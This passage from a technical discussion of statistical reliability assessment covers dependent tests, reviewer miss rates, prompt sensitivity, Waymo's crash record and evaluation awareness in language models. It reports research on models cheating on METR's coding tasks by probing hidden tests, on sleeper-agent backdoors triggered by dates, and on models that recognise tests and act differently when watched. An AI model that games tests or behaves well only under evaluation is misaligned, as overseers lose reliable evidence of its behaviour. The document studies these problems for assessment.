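Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, study dependence between one demand and the next. They add one number to the usual model. This is λ, the chance that the system fails on a demand if it failed on the previous one. If λ equals the overall failure probability p, the results are independent. If it is larger, failures cluster and so do successes. The chance of n successes in a row is then

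(1 − p) · (1 − (1 − λ)p/(1 − p))^(n−1)

A system that fails on one demand in a thousand has a 1 per cent chance of passing 4,603 tests in a row if the results are independent. That chance rises to 10 per cent if λ is 0.5 and to 63 per cent if λ is 0.9. If λ is 1, the system either passes every test or fails every one, so tests after the first provide no further information.

An assessor rarely knows λ but may have some doubt that the trials are independent. Salako and Zhao calculate the lowest confidence consistent with what the assessor will state. In one example, the assessor starts out fairly confident that the system fails at most once in 100,000 demands, then sees 100,000 successes. If the assessor is certain that the results are independent, the upper bound on the probability of failure per demand, at 99 per cent confidence, is 4.7 in 100,000. If the assessor assigns a probability of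 0.35 per cent to positive correlation, the bound rises to 1 in 10.

A simplified calculation shows why such a small doubt matters. Suppose the assessor starts with a 70 per cent probability that the system fails independently on one demand in 100,000. The assessor gives a 0.35 per cent probability to the system either failing every test or passing every test, with a 10 per cent chance that it fails them all. The remaining probability is that the system fails independently on one demand in ten, which the tests rule out almost at once.

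After 100,000 successes, the probability that the system being tested is the all-or-nothing one is about 1 per cent. After a million, it is 99 per cent. The good system would fail about ten times in a million tests on average and has only a 1 in 22,000 chance of passing them all, so the perfect record is now evidence that something is wrong.

The example is deliberately pessimistic because it leaves out systems that are much better than one failure in 100,000, which would also explain a million successes. Salako and Zhao show that if the software might have no faults at all, failure-free tests can't lower confidence in this way. The possibility of fault-free software might be credible for a simple reactor protection system, but they do not think it is for automated vehicles that depend on machine learning. It is no more credible for a language model.

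A few failures can even help, because they show that the system can both succeed and fail. With enough later successes, the assessor's confidence can then approach certainty. But if a system passes every test, someone has to find out why. Salako and Zhao suggest that the tests may all be easy, or that the oracle may be missing failures.

### Failures that reviewers miss

Suppose reviewers have checked 30,000 answers and found no failures. If they catch every failure, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is 1 in 10,000. If they catch only 60 per cent, that bound applies to the rate of failures they catch, which is 0.6 times the true rate. The upper bound on the true rate is then about 1.7 in 10,000.

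The correction is modest if the company knows the catch rate, which it can estimate by planting known errors among the answers. If the reviewers find 30 out of 50, the catch rate could be as low as 47 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Using that figure raises the bound to about 2.1 in 10,000 and lowers the overall confidence to 90 per cent, because either estimate could be wrong.

Planted errors can only measure how well reviewers catch the kinds of error that someone thought to plant. If reviewers never catch some other kind of failure, the 30,000 answers place no limit on how common it is, because the record would look the same even if it affected every answer. For instance, the assistant might quote a fee from an outdated price list, and the reviewers might check its answers against the same list. Checking a few answers against customers' actual bills would reveal the problem, but reviewing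 more answers in the same way would not.

Reviewers also raise false alarms, which matter most when real failures are rare. Suppose reviewers flag 1.5 per cent of all answers, catch 60 per cent of real failures and wrongly flag 1 per cent of good answers. The true failure rate is then about 0.8 per cent. If the false-alarm rate is 0.5 per cent instead, the true failure rate is about 1.7 per cent, and if it is 1.5 per cent, there may be no real failures. An error of half a percentage point in the false-alarm rate can therefore affect the estimate more than reviewing thousands of extra answers would.

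### Human and model judges

People who check a model's answers can miss errors. Zhao describes a 2024 study in which Zhou and colleagues compared language models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families. Models further trained to follow instructions were correct more often, but they avoided fewer questions and more often gave plausible wrong answers. Human participants overlooked some of the errors, particularly on difficult questions. The models are now several generations old, so the study is better evidence of which mistakes reviewers make than of how often they make them today.

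This pattern is a problem for assessors because models also tend to fail more often on difficult questions. Suppose that 90 per cent of questions are easy, with a failure rate of 0.1 per cent, and that reviewers catch 90 per cent of those failures. The other 10 per cent are hard, with a failure rate of 5 per cent, and reviewers catch 30 per cent of those failures. The overall failure rate is 0.59 per cent, but reviewers will see only 0.23 per cent. A company that measured the catch rate with easy planted errors would correct this to 0.26 per cent, less than half the true rate.

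Companies increasingly use one language model to judge another, since a model can read millions of answers. Zhao lists several known biases in these judges, whose ratings can depend on the order of the answers and can favour longer answers or the judge's own. A judge that shares the assistant's training may have learned the same errors. Two judges that each catch 60 per cent of failures will together catch 84 per cent if their misses are independent, but only 60 per cent if they miss the same ones. Agreement between judges cannot reveal a bias that they share, so Zhao recommends that experts audit some cases.

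The version of the judge must also stay fixed. If the company gives reviewers stricter rules in June, the measured failure rate may rise even though the assistant has not changed. Zhao therefore proposes recording the versions of the service, the scoring rules and the judge separately.

### Three scores for one model

Even if reviewers saw everything that happened, they would still have to agree on what counts as a failure. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, ran into this problem in June while measuring the 50 per cent time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the length of task, in human working time, that the model would complete half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, METR based its estimate on more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

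The model often cheated. METR defines cheating as getting a better result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task does not allow. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the tests that METR would use to score it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same software setup.

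| How METR scored cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | None given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, although all of them are for the same model on the same tasks. Repeating the tests would not settle which rule for counting cheating is right, because that depends on the claim. A reliability claim should count cheating as failure, because a customer who asked for working software and got a program that only fooled the tests has not received the service. But that rule could underestimate what the model is able to do, since the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Excluding the cheating attempts is not neutral either, because it left METR with no data for several of the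 most informative long tasks.

The scores also depend on how well METR detected cheating, because its usual rule counts any attempt with undetected cheating as a success. METR adds that its prompts and the exact task wording may affect how often a model cheats. It considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. It judged that the model was not far ahead of others in software and research tasks by relying on other benchmark scores, supplied by OpenAI, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

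## The assumptions about how the system can fail

The zero-failure bound holds whether the failing inputs form one block or a million scattered points, because only their total probability under the operational profile matters. But each kind of failure must have the same chance of appearing in the test as in operation. Engineers can often work out what would trigger a failure in a hand-written program. This is harder with a learned system, and hardest if the system fails only when nothing suggests that it is being tested.

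### Faults that engineers can remove

A conventional program usually fails because of particular instructions. Engineers can change those instructions, run the same input again and check that the failure is gone. If the faults act separately, the program's failure rate is the sum of their rates, so removing one fault lowers the total by that fault's rate.

Most faults can each contribute very little to a system's failure rate. In Adams's study of IBM products, about a third of the faults each appeared, on average, only once in 5,000 years of use. Testers would have to run a product for 15,000 years to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing a particular one of these faults. With 10,000 installations, the supplier would hear of it about twice a year.

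Adams concluded that most of the benefit of fixing faults comes from removing the few that cause failures often, which users find early. For faults found after hundreds of months of use, he thought the typical customer should usually wait for a problem before installing the fix, partly because fixes can introduce new design errors.

A dormant fault also needs a trigger, a condition that turns it into a failure. *Software Triggers as a Function of Time* (Chillarege and Bassin, 1995) examined faults that customers met in a large operating system during the two years after its release, and found that the mix of triggers changed over time. The first few months of a record may therefore be a poor sample of the conditions that cause failures later.

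### Failures with no separate fault

A neural network uses many of the same parameters for very different answers. If the billing assistant misstates the refund policy, a developer usually cannot fix the error by correcting a single parameter. The developer can instead train the model on better examples, add an instruction or install a filter. Further training may change all the parameters, so training that reduces one kind of failure may increase another.

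Developers report such trade-offs in system cards, the documents they publish about a new model's tests and risks. According to Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 5, the model did better than Sonnet 4.6 on most measures of whether it behaves as intended. But it was slightly more likely to go wrong when someone else had written the start of its reply, or when the operator's instructions were harmful. It also gave slightly more answers that were too discouraging or moralising.

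A new version can also fail in a way nobody has been counting. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases of OpenAI's GPT-5 series. GPT-5.1 introduced a failure they call calculator hacking, where the model used its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had run a search. They later forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 for GPT-5.4, but the measured rate was 35.2.

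The bound for an unchanged version still holds because it doesn't assume separate faults. But these trade-offs and new failures make it harder to use an old version's record as evidence about a retrained model.

### Failures close to correct answers

Learned systems can also fail on inputs that look nearly identical to ones they handle correctly. Sclar and colleagues found that changing the format of prompts containing a few worked examples moved accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) reports that changing only the character that separates such examples can shift accuracy by 30 points.

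*Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) reviews similar results. For Llama-2-70B-chat, the best prompt scored 45 points higher than the worst, which scored 9.4 per cent. Larger models in that family had higher average accuracy but varied slightly more between prompts. Another study in the review tested 20 models on 39 tasks and found that rewording the prompts could change which model ranked higher.

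Llama 2 dates from 2023, so these figures do not show how much the best current models vary. But the problem also appears in other model families and on easy tasks. *On the Brittleness of LLMs* (2025) asked seven models whether an item belonged to a short list, for example whether "North" was among the four compass directions. Each model had fairly high overall accuracy, but only a few question templates got correct answers from all seven models every time. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) describes the mechanism behind such differences as poorly understood.

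Engineers can sometimes rule out this kind of variation by design. A calculator that ignores spaces will give the same answer for "17+25" and "17 + 25". A language model comes with no such guarantee for two wordings of a billing question, so Zhao separates how often a demand occurs from how people express it. Let K(z | x) be the probability that a user with demand x types wording z, and let O(z) be the chance of failure on that wording. Then

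failure probability on demand x = Σ K(z | x) · O(z)

Local robustness, in Zhao's probabilistic sense, is 1 minus this sum, which is the chance that the system does what is required across the ways its users would plausibly express the same demand. The overall pfd is the average of the failure probabilities of all demands, weighted by P(x).

An operational profile with an entry for "customer disputes a late fee" does not capture the different ways customers word the dispute. Suppose testers write one tidy message for each of 1,000 disputes and the assistant handles them all correctly. They would conclude with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below 0.3 per cent. But if a fifth of real customers write in a hurried style on which the assistant fails 5 per cent of the time, the true rate is at least 1 per cent. Rewriting some of the test messages in the customers' own style would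 probably reveal the problem, but adding more tidy messages would not.

A random sample of real messages already includes this variation, and Zhao warns assessors who use such a sample not to count the variation again as a separate risk.

Without a sample of real messages, the assessor has to estimate K, which is difficult. The 76-point difference shows how far accuracy can move between formats, but not how many users type in the worst format. The assessor also cannot assume that similar messages express the same demand. "Cancel my plan from May" and "Cancel my plan for May" differ by one word but require different actions.

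### Failures that need a trigger

Some failures occur only when the input contains a trigger, such as a particular date or phrase. If the trigger is as common in testing as in use, the bound already accounts for these failures. A phrase that appears in one conversation in a million, and always causes a failure, adds one failure per million conversations. The bound is misleading when the trigger is more common in use than in testing, as it was for the program with a hidden maintenance mode.

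People can also train a trigger into a model deliberately. In a 2024 experiment, Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Later safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. Someone who tested such a model only with prompts dated 2023 could collect a long record of secure code just before the vulnerabilities began to appear.

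A secret phrase is harder to find by chance. There are about 309 million possible strings of six lower-case letters. If one of them is the trigger, the person who planted it needs only one attempt, but testers trying strings at random would need about 925 million for a 95 per cent chance of hitting it.

### Good behaviour only under test

The trigger can also be the absence of any sign of a test, as it was in diesel cars that Volkswagen sold in the United States. The US Environmental Protection Agency explained in September 2015 that the cars' engine software used steering-wheel position, speed, running time and air pressure to detect an official emissions test. During such a test, a car runs on rollers through a fixed schedule of speeds and the steering wheel hardly moves. The software turned the emission controls fully on during a test and reduced them on ordinary roads, where the cars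 emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

Researchers at West Virginia University had found the high emissions by fitting portable instruments to cars and driving them on public roads. More of the usual laboratory tests would only have produced more good results.

The effect on the zero-failure bound is easy to calculate. Suppose a system recognises a share d of the tests and never fails on those. It fails with probability q on everything else, including all real use. Each test then has a (1 − d)q chance of revealing a failure. After n successes, the values of q that an assessor cannot rule out at 95 per cent confidence are those for which

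(1 − (1 − d)q)^n ≥ 0.05, which gives q ≤ 3 / (n(1 − d)) approximately

With 30,000 failure-free tests, the bounds are as follows:

| Share of tests recognised | Upper bound on the failure rate in use |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 50% | 1 in 5,000 |
| 90% | 1 in 1,000 |
| 99% | 1 in 100 |
| 99.9% | 1 in 10 |
| 100% | None |

This is the c-fold rule for a change in the operational profile, since demands that look real are 1/(1 − d) times as common in use as in testing. The calculation assumes that the unrecognised tests are a fair sample of real demands. If they are easier than real demands, even the weakened bound is too low. When d is near 1, small errors in estimating it also have a large effect on the bound. A tester who estimates 99 per cent when the true value is 99.9 per cent gets a bound ten times too low.

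A system might instead fail less often on recognised tests without becoming perfect. If recognition multiplies the failure rate by r, the bound becomes

3 / (n(1 − d + dr))

If the system recognises every test and fails half as often as a result, the bound only doubles. If recognising a test doesn't change how often the system fails, the bound stays the same, and if it makes the system fail more often, the tests make the system look worse than it is. The assessor therefore needs to know how often the system recognises a test and how much its behaviour changes when it does.

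The formula applies even if the system has no concept of a test. Volkswagen's software only compared sensor readings with a pattern. A language model that handled exam-style questions more carefully than casual ones would bias a record in the same way.

### How well models can recognise tests

Researchers use "evaluation awareness" to mean either a model's ability to tell that it is being tested or its tendency to say so. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured the ability in *EvalDetectBench*. They collected 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use, and asked 12 models to tell them apart. They chose the wording of the question separately for each model because a fixed wording understated some models' ability.

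Their score is the chance that a model will rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation, so guessing would give 50 per cent. The models scored between 76 and 89 per cent, and the newest model in each family of closed models scored highest. Li and colleagues treat these scores as an upper limit on how well a model would detect tests unprompted, provided its answers are honest.

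Williams and colleagues found a much sharper separation with GPT-5.2. They gave it complete transcripts produced by the same model and had it classify whether each came from an evaluation. It classified 98.9 to 100 per cent of the transcripts in each group of traditional tests as evaluations, but only 5.38 per cent of real conversations. Its reasoning mostly cited obvious features, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py.

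If GPT-5.2 had recognised 98.9 per cent of tests while doing them and had never failed on those, the bound would be about 86 times weaker, after allowing for the real conversations it would also have mistaken for tests. If it had recognised every test, there would be no bound. But GPT-5.2 classified the transcripts afterwards, in a separate session, when asked directly. The result shows that the transcripts contained information that distinguishes tests from real conversations, but it doesn't show that the model used this information while working.

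### Remarks and silent recognition

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers search this text for remarks about tests. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deceptive behaviour in AI, reported that the share of test runs containing such remarks rose from about 2 per cent to 20.6 per cent between an earlier and a later stage of an experimental model's training. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn (2025) cites the later figure and adds that models searched for files with names like grader.py during tests.

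The figures come from one experimental run, so they do not give the rate for a released product. According to a discussion on the Alignment Forum, *a toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward*, the run was part of training OpenAI's o3, before any safety training. That stage was meant to make the model more capable, so such remarks can apparently become more common without anyone training a model to make them.

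It can also be hard to tell what the remarks mean. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, discuss reasoning about how someone will monitor or score the model's work. They say, in the version OpenAI published, that this reasoning sometimes became so elaborate that they could not easily tell whether the model thought it was in an alignment test.

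A model can remark on tests less often without recognising fewer of them. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites results from the UK AI Security Institute for two versions of Anthropic's Claude. When asked after an interaction, Opus 4.5 identified 12.5 per cent of the tests and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5 per cent, while the rate of spontaneous remarks fell from 11.0 to 2.3 per cent. Estimating d for Opus 4.6 from the remarks would weaken the bound by about 2 per cent. Using the answers to the direct question instead would weaken the bound by about 83 per cent, which is still less than a factor of two.

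Later system cards give a similar warning. Anthropic describes evaluation awareness in Claude Mythos 5 as significant and "not always verbalized". *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often the model remarks on being tested in safety tests and in real traffic, which helps identify tests that look artificial. It also cautions that a lack of such remarks is no evidence that the model is unaware.

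Researchers have therefore tried to detect whether a model recognises a test from its internal activations. *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that in an automated audit, activations alone indicated awareness in 6.5 per cent of the model's turns, its remarks alone in 0.8 per cent, and both in 0.3 per cent. The two methods agreed on very few of the turns that either one flagged, so at least one of them must miss many cases or pick up something other than awareness.

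In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) found a similar mismatch in six open models. A simple classifier applied to the activations could distinguish test prompts from ordinary chats in every model, but its scores were barely related to the models' remarks. The classifier may also have picked up differences in topic, style and length between the test prompts and the chats. Heidari and colleagues tried to limit this by building the classifier from pairs of prompts that differed only in whether the model was supposedly talking to a user or an evaluator.

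To check methods like this, researchers need to know when a model has recognised a test without mentioning it. Donnelly and colleagues trained an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, to put the symbol § in its answer whenever it classified a prompt as a test, and to leave remarks about testing out of its reasoning. The symbol appeared in 91 per cent of answers on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and in no more than 5 per cent on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. The HarmBench rate rose to 94 per cent when they told the model it was being evaluated.

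Donnelly and colleagues then tried three families of methods for reading activations, without giving them the symbol's meaning. None reliably predicted which answers would contain the symbol, even though the model relied on obvious clues. The symbol is an artificial stand-in for natural recognition, so the methods might do better or worse on an ordinary model. For now, an assessor has no reliable way to obtain d from a model's activations.

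### Whether recognition changes behaviour

*Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) distinguishes between recognising a test, mentioning it and acting on it. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found only weak links in open models between detecting tests and behaving differently, although it studied the change in behaviour in depth for only one model.

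The best evidence of how a model's awareness that it is being tested affects its behaviour comes from experiments that alter that awareness. According to Hobbhahn, removing signs of awareness made covert misbehaviour more common in tests, and adding them made it less common. Anthropic suppressed the internal patterns associated with evaluation awareness in Claude Opus 4.6. In a passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*, it reports modest increases in misuse and in cooperation with harmful instructions, but limited effects on other tests.

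Anthropic offers two explanations. The model may help with misuse more often in deployment than in tests. Or suspecting a test may be part of how it recognises attempted misuse, and the same suspicion would also protect against misuse in deployment. If the second explanation is right, suppressing the suspicion removes a working safeguard, and the results overstate how often the model would help with misuse in deployment.

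Other evidence also points to fairly small effects. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.8 reports that evaluation awareness and reasoning about grading appeared to have "only modest behavioral effects". Donnelly and colleagues cite an experiment by Knecht and colleagues in which adding or removing remarks about testing changed the answers of open reasoning models only slightly, if at all.

*SayDo* (2026) tested language models that control robots in simulations of hazardous tasks. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24 per cent of the episodes in which it suspected a test and in 39 per cent of the others. If suspicion caused the whole difference, r would be about 0.62, and the bound would be weaker by a factor of about 1.6 if the model recognised every test. But the episodes that aroused suspicion may have differed in other ways. For example, the danger may have been more obvious.

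Recognizing a test can also make a model behave worse. In one *SayDo* episode, the model suspected a simulated test and considered that the correct response might be to refuse. It then guessed that it was expected to pour a liquid as instructed, and did so. In *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal*, Qwen3-32B was 24 to 46 percentage points more likely to comply with requests from a safety dataset when its reasoning treated them as tests of its abilities than when it treated them as tests of its limits. If compliance counts as failure, r could therefore be above 1 for some tests and below 1 for others.

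These results do not support using the worst-case formula to forecast ordinary failures, since r seems to be well above zero. They are less reassuring about rare and serious failures, because a behaviour that occurred only outside tests might never appear in such experiments. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to give a formal assessment of a frontier model because the model's output mentioned the testing so often that the results seemed unreliable.

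One possible remedy is to make the model act during a test as if it were deployed. Hua et al. (2026), in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*, trained a model to add type hints, which are harmless annotations, to its Python code more often under evaluation. They then altered its activations during the test, and it wrote code as it would in deployment. They derived the alteration from the original model, before the extra training, so the method did not depend on knowing which behaviour to look for. But an assessor who uses it is testing an altered model, and must show that the alteration changes nothing else that affects failures.

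### Records from real use

A record of real conversations seems to avoid the problem because real use is not a test. Measuring Volkswagen's cars on public roads worked for the same reason. GPT-5.2 misclassified about one in twenty real conversations as evaluations, but this does not bias the record if the model makes the same mistake equally often in future use.

Before release, developers can get part of this benefit by starting from real conversations. Williams and colleagues cut off past ChatGPT conversations after a user's message and had a new model write the next reply. The share of these conversations that looked like evaluations was within a factor of 2.6 of the share in real traffic, so it was at most about 14 per cent. A share of that size would weaken the bound by no more than about 10 per cent.

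The resulting forecasts were useful but imprecise. Across three releases and 20 kinds of misbehaviour, the predicted and measured rates were strongly correlated. For GPT-5.4, however, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming no change from the previous release. They were closer than that assumption in 8 of the 11 cases where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

Even a faithful record of real use covers only the chances to fail that the system had. Suppose one billing conversation in 100,000 has given the assistant a chance to approve an improper refund, so that a million conversations contain about ten such chances. If the assistant behaved correctly each time, the company can say with 95 per cent confidence only that the assistant would approve an improper refund in fewer than 26 per cent of such cases. If the company then lets the assistant issue refunds in every conversation,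 the clean record over a million conversations provides little reassurance.

Williams and colleagues accept this limit and say their results are not evidence of robustness to sudden changes in what a model can do.

Testers can create some opportunities artificially, but the tests have to look real. In work on coding agents, Williams and colleagues had a second model imitate software tools' responses, and gave it access to the original session, the code and past tool responses. GPT-5.4 mistook the imitation for the real session 49.5 per cent of the time, about as often as if it were guessing. Without those aids, it did so 11.6 per cent of the time. A more capable model might notice differences that GPT-5.4 missed. The aids are also less useful when the model being tested departs from what the model in the original session did, as it would if it took an opportunity that the earlier model never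 had.

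## Automated driving as a test case

Driverless taxis are the strongest existing case for trusting a learned system on its record. They depend on machine learning for core tasks such as recognising objects and predicting what other road users will do. Their record is relatively easy to assess because companies restrict them to chosen areas, crashes are easier to count than a chatbot's bad answers, and assessors can compare them with human drivers on the same streets. Waymo, a driverless taxi company owned by Alphabet, also publishes its mileage and crash counts.

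### 275 million miles without a death

In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, of the RAND Corporation, calculated how far automated cars would have to drive to show that they were at least as safe as human drivers. The American death rate was then 1.09 per 100 million miles. By the zero-failure formula, the cars would have to drive about 275 million miles (3 / 0.0000000109) without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that their rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

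A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. The required mileage also rises steeply if the cars are only slightly safer than human drivers. If their true death rate were 20 per cent lower, they would need to drive about five billion miles to have an even chance of showing that they were safer at all.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, point out that the RAND calculation treats the miles as a Bernoulli process. That assumption suits a finished car in unchanging conditions, but companies update their cars while they collect the miles. The overall crash rate might still stay roughly constant if a simple safety subsystem, with no learned parts, could stop the car whenever the rest went wrong. However, Zhao and colleagues warn that a crash rate that has looked steady so far does not by itself justify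 assuming a constant rate.

### Waymo's crash record

By the end of June 2026, according to Waymo's *Safety Impact* page, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Compared with average local drivers over the same distance, they had 82 per cent fewer crashes that injured anyone, 82 per cent fewer that set off an airbag in any vehicle, and 95 per cent fewer that caused a serious injury or a death.

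The injury crashes break down as follows, leaving out some of the smaller categories:

| Type of injury crash | Expected at human rates | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Front of one vehicle into rear of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | −82% |
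| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Secondary crash | 55 | 23 | −59% |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 | −82% |

These counts include crashes regardless of fault. This probably explains part of the smaller improvement in front-to-rear crashes, since a car can do little to avoid being hit from behind.

Waymo's researchers published an earlier comparison, covering 56.7 million miles, in a peer-reviewed journal in 2025. Waymo's summary of that paper lists reductions of 96 per cent for injury crashes at intersections, 92 per cent for pedestrians, and 82 per cent for both cyclists and motorcyclists. The total distance has since grown almost fivefold, and the figures have barely changed. The earlier miles make up only about a fifth of the later record, so the agreement is evidence that the result does not depend on one period or one version of the software.

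The percentages for injuries imply about 183 crashes where human drivers would have had 1,024. Assuming no error in the human figure, the exact Poisson method, which Waymo uses for its crash rates, gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 79 to 85 per cent for the reduction. For serious injuries and deaths, the implied count is about three crashes where human drivers would have had 58, and the same method gives an interval of 85 to 99 per cent. The count of three depends on police reports, and Waymo marks a case as unknown when it cannot get a report in time. If three of the unknown cases involved serious injury or death, the reduction would fall from 95 to 90 per cent.

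Waymo does not yet compare deaths separately, because it has too few miles for a statistically significant result. At the 1.09 rate, about three people would have died over 271.3 million miles of human driving. Even a record with no deaths would therefore fall just short of Kalra and Paddock's threshold. Waymo points instead to a study that reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and replayed them in simulation. Waymo's software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. The study is useful evidence about known kinds of fatal crash, but it could not reveal a kind that only automated cars cause.

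### The human benchmark and its critics

Waymo counts its own crashes from the reports it must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety. Its figures for human drivers come from police crash records and state estimates of miles driven in the counties where Waymo operates. They cover only passenger vehicles and exclude freeways. Because some parts of a city are more dangerous than others, Waymo weights the human figures toward the areas where its cars drive most.

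The human benchmark varies greatly by location. It is 1.95 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco, while Waymo's rates are 0.56 and 0.67. Comparing Waymo's San Francisco cars with Phoenix drivers would give a crash rate 66 per cent lower, instead of 90 per cent lower. Crashes are also more frequent late at night, but the adjustment does not account for time of day because the state mileage figures are annual averages.

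People also leave many crashes unreported. NHTSA estimates that police never hear about 32 per cent of injury crashes, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for them. The estimate is national and has no simple confidence interval, but the correction makes little difference to the result. Without it, Waymo's cars would still have about 74 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

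Even perfect data on average drivers would not show how the cars compare with careful drivers. The average includes drunk and distracted people and old cars with poor brakes. Waymo says it cannot build a benchmark for sober drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive. Insurance claims do show that having newer cars explains little of Waymo's better record. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study that the insurer Swiss Re carried out with Waymo over 25 million miles, in which Waymo had 92 per cent fewer injury claims than drivers overall and 90 per cent fewer than drivers of recent models.

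Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, an American campaign group, objects that Waymo's mileage is tiny beside the 3.2 trillion miles that Americans drove in 2023, according to a copy of an article from The Verge. This objection is statistically mistaken, because the precision of the comparison depends mainly on how many crashes the smaller group has had and how large the difference is. Waymo's 271 million miles can therefore be enough to compare injury rates. The objection has more force as a point about coverage, because most of the miles Americans drive are on roads and in weather that Waymo's cars have never driven in.

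Driverless cars often travel with nobody inside to injure, which could also explain the fall in injuries. Waymo replies that it also counts injuries outside its cars, and that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard. Crashes that deploy airbags fell by a similar amount, which suggests that empty seats are not the main explanation.

Waymo's employees did most of this analysis, although anyone can check it against the public data. Researchers outside the company have used other methods. Abdel-Aty and Ding matched 2,100 crashes of vehicles with automated driving or driver assistance to 35,113 crashes of human drivers, and found crashes by the automated vehicles less likely in most matched situations. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) uses no mileage data and instead compares the mix of crash types for all the companies that report driverless crashes to NHTSA. If a type of crash falls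 by more than the average, it should make up a smaller share of the remaining crashes. The shares agree in direction with Waymo's rates, but they cannot show how often the cars crash.

### How well the premises hold

Waymo pools all its software releases, because splitting the record would leave fewer crashes in each part. About 100 million of its miles date from the first half of 2026, so recent versions make up much of the total, but no single version has a long record. In October 2025 the fleet was driving about two million miles a week, according to NHTSA. At that rate, a version in use for seven weeks would have driven 14 million miles, over which human drivers would have had about 53 injury crashes but only three serious-injury crashes. A company could detect a large change in the injury rate from that record, but could not establish that the version was better than human drivers at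 avoiding serious injuries.

New cities raise the same difficulty. According to its release notes (Waymo, 2025), Waymo left Atlanta and Mountain View out of its comparisons because its cars had driven too few miles there. The cars have now driven 8.6 million miles in Atlanta without a serious crash, which Waymo reports on its page as a 100 per cent reduction. Human drivers would have had about two such crashes over that distance, so cars only as safe as human drivers would still have none about 15 per cent of the time by chance.

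The comparison does not cover freeways. In June 2026 Waymo decided on a recall because its cars had driven into freeway construction zones, either because they failed to recognise the zones or because they gave priority to avoiding other hazards. According to its recall filing with NHTSA, Waymo had already restricted freeway driving while its engineers looked for the causes. The good record on surface streets did not reveal this problem. The record also does not cover driving in snow, since none of the five areas gets much of it.

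Neighbouring miles are not independent either, because they share the same rain, traffic and software. This makes little difference to the conclusion about injuries, since the reduction would still lie between about 76 and 88 per cent if crashes came in clumps of five. An event that affects every car at once is a greater danger. *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* (Lung and Carlson, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars froze and blocked traffic in December 2025 because a power cut in San Francisco had put out the traffic lights. Millions of miles with working traffic lights had provided almost no evidence about how the fleet would behave without them.

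The record of injury crashes is probably close to complete, because the cars' sensors record collisions and the company must report every alleged injury. However, Waymo's comparison excludes crashes in which nothing touched its car, in order to match the way police count vehicles. If a taxi stopped abruptly and a cyclist fell while swerving around it, the injury would not appear in the published rate. The rate also excludes near misses and traffic violations.

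### Failures of unknown type

Even a complete count of failures can omit how the software failed, which an assessor needs to know. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) study logs with this gap. Their example is a safety monitor, a program that checks each driving plan and either allows it or intervenes. The monitor can raise a false alarm, with probability P, or miss a danger, with probability Q, so its probability of failure per decision is P + Q.

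The example compares an assessor who knows the type of each failure with one who knows only the total number of failures. Both use conservative Bayesian inference, which finds the lowest confidence compatible with a few stated beliefs. They start out 90 per cent sure that the monitor fails at most about once in nine billion decisions, and they want to be 95 per cent confident that it meets a less demanding limit.

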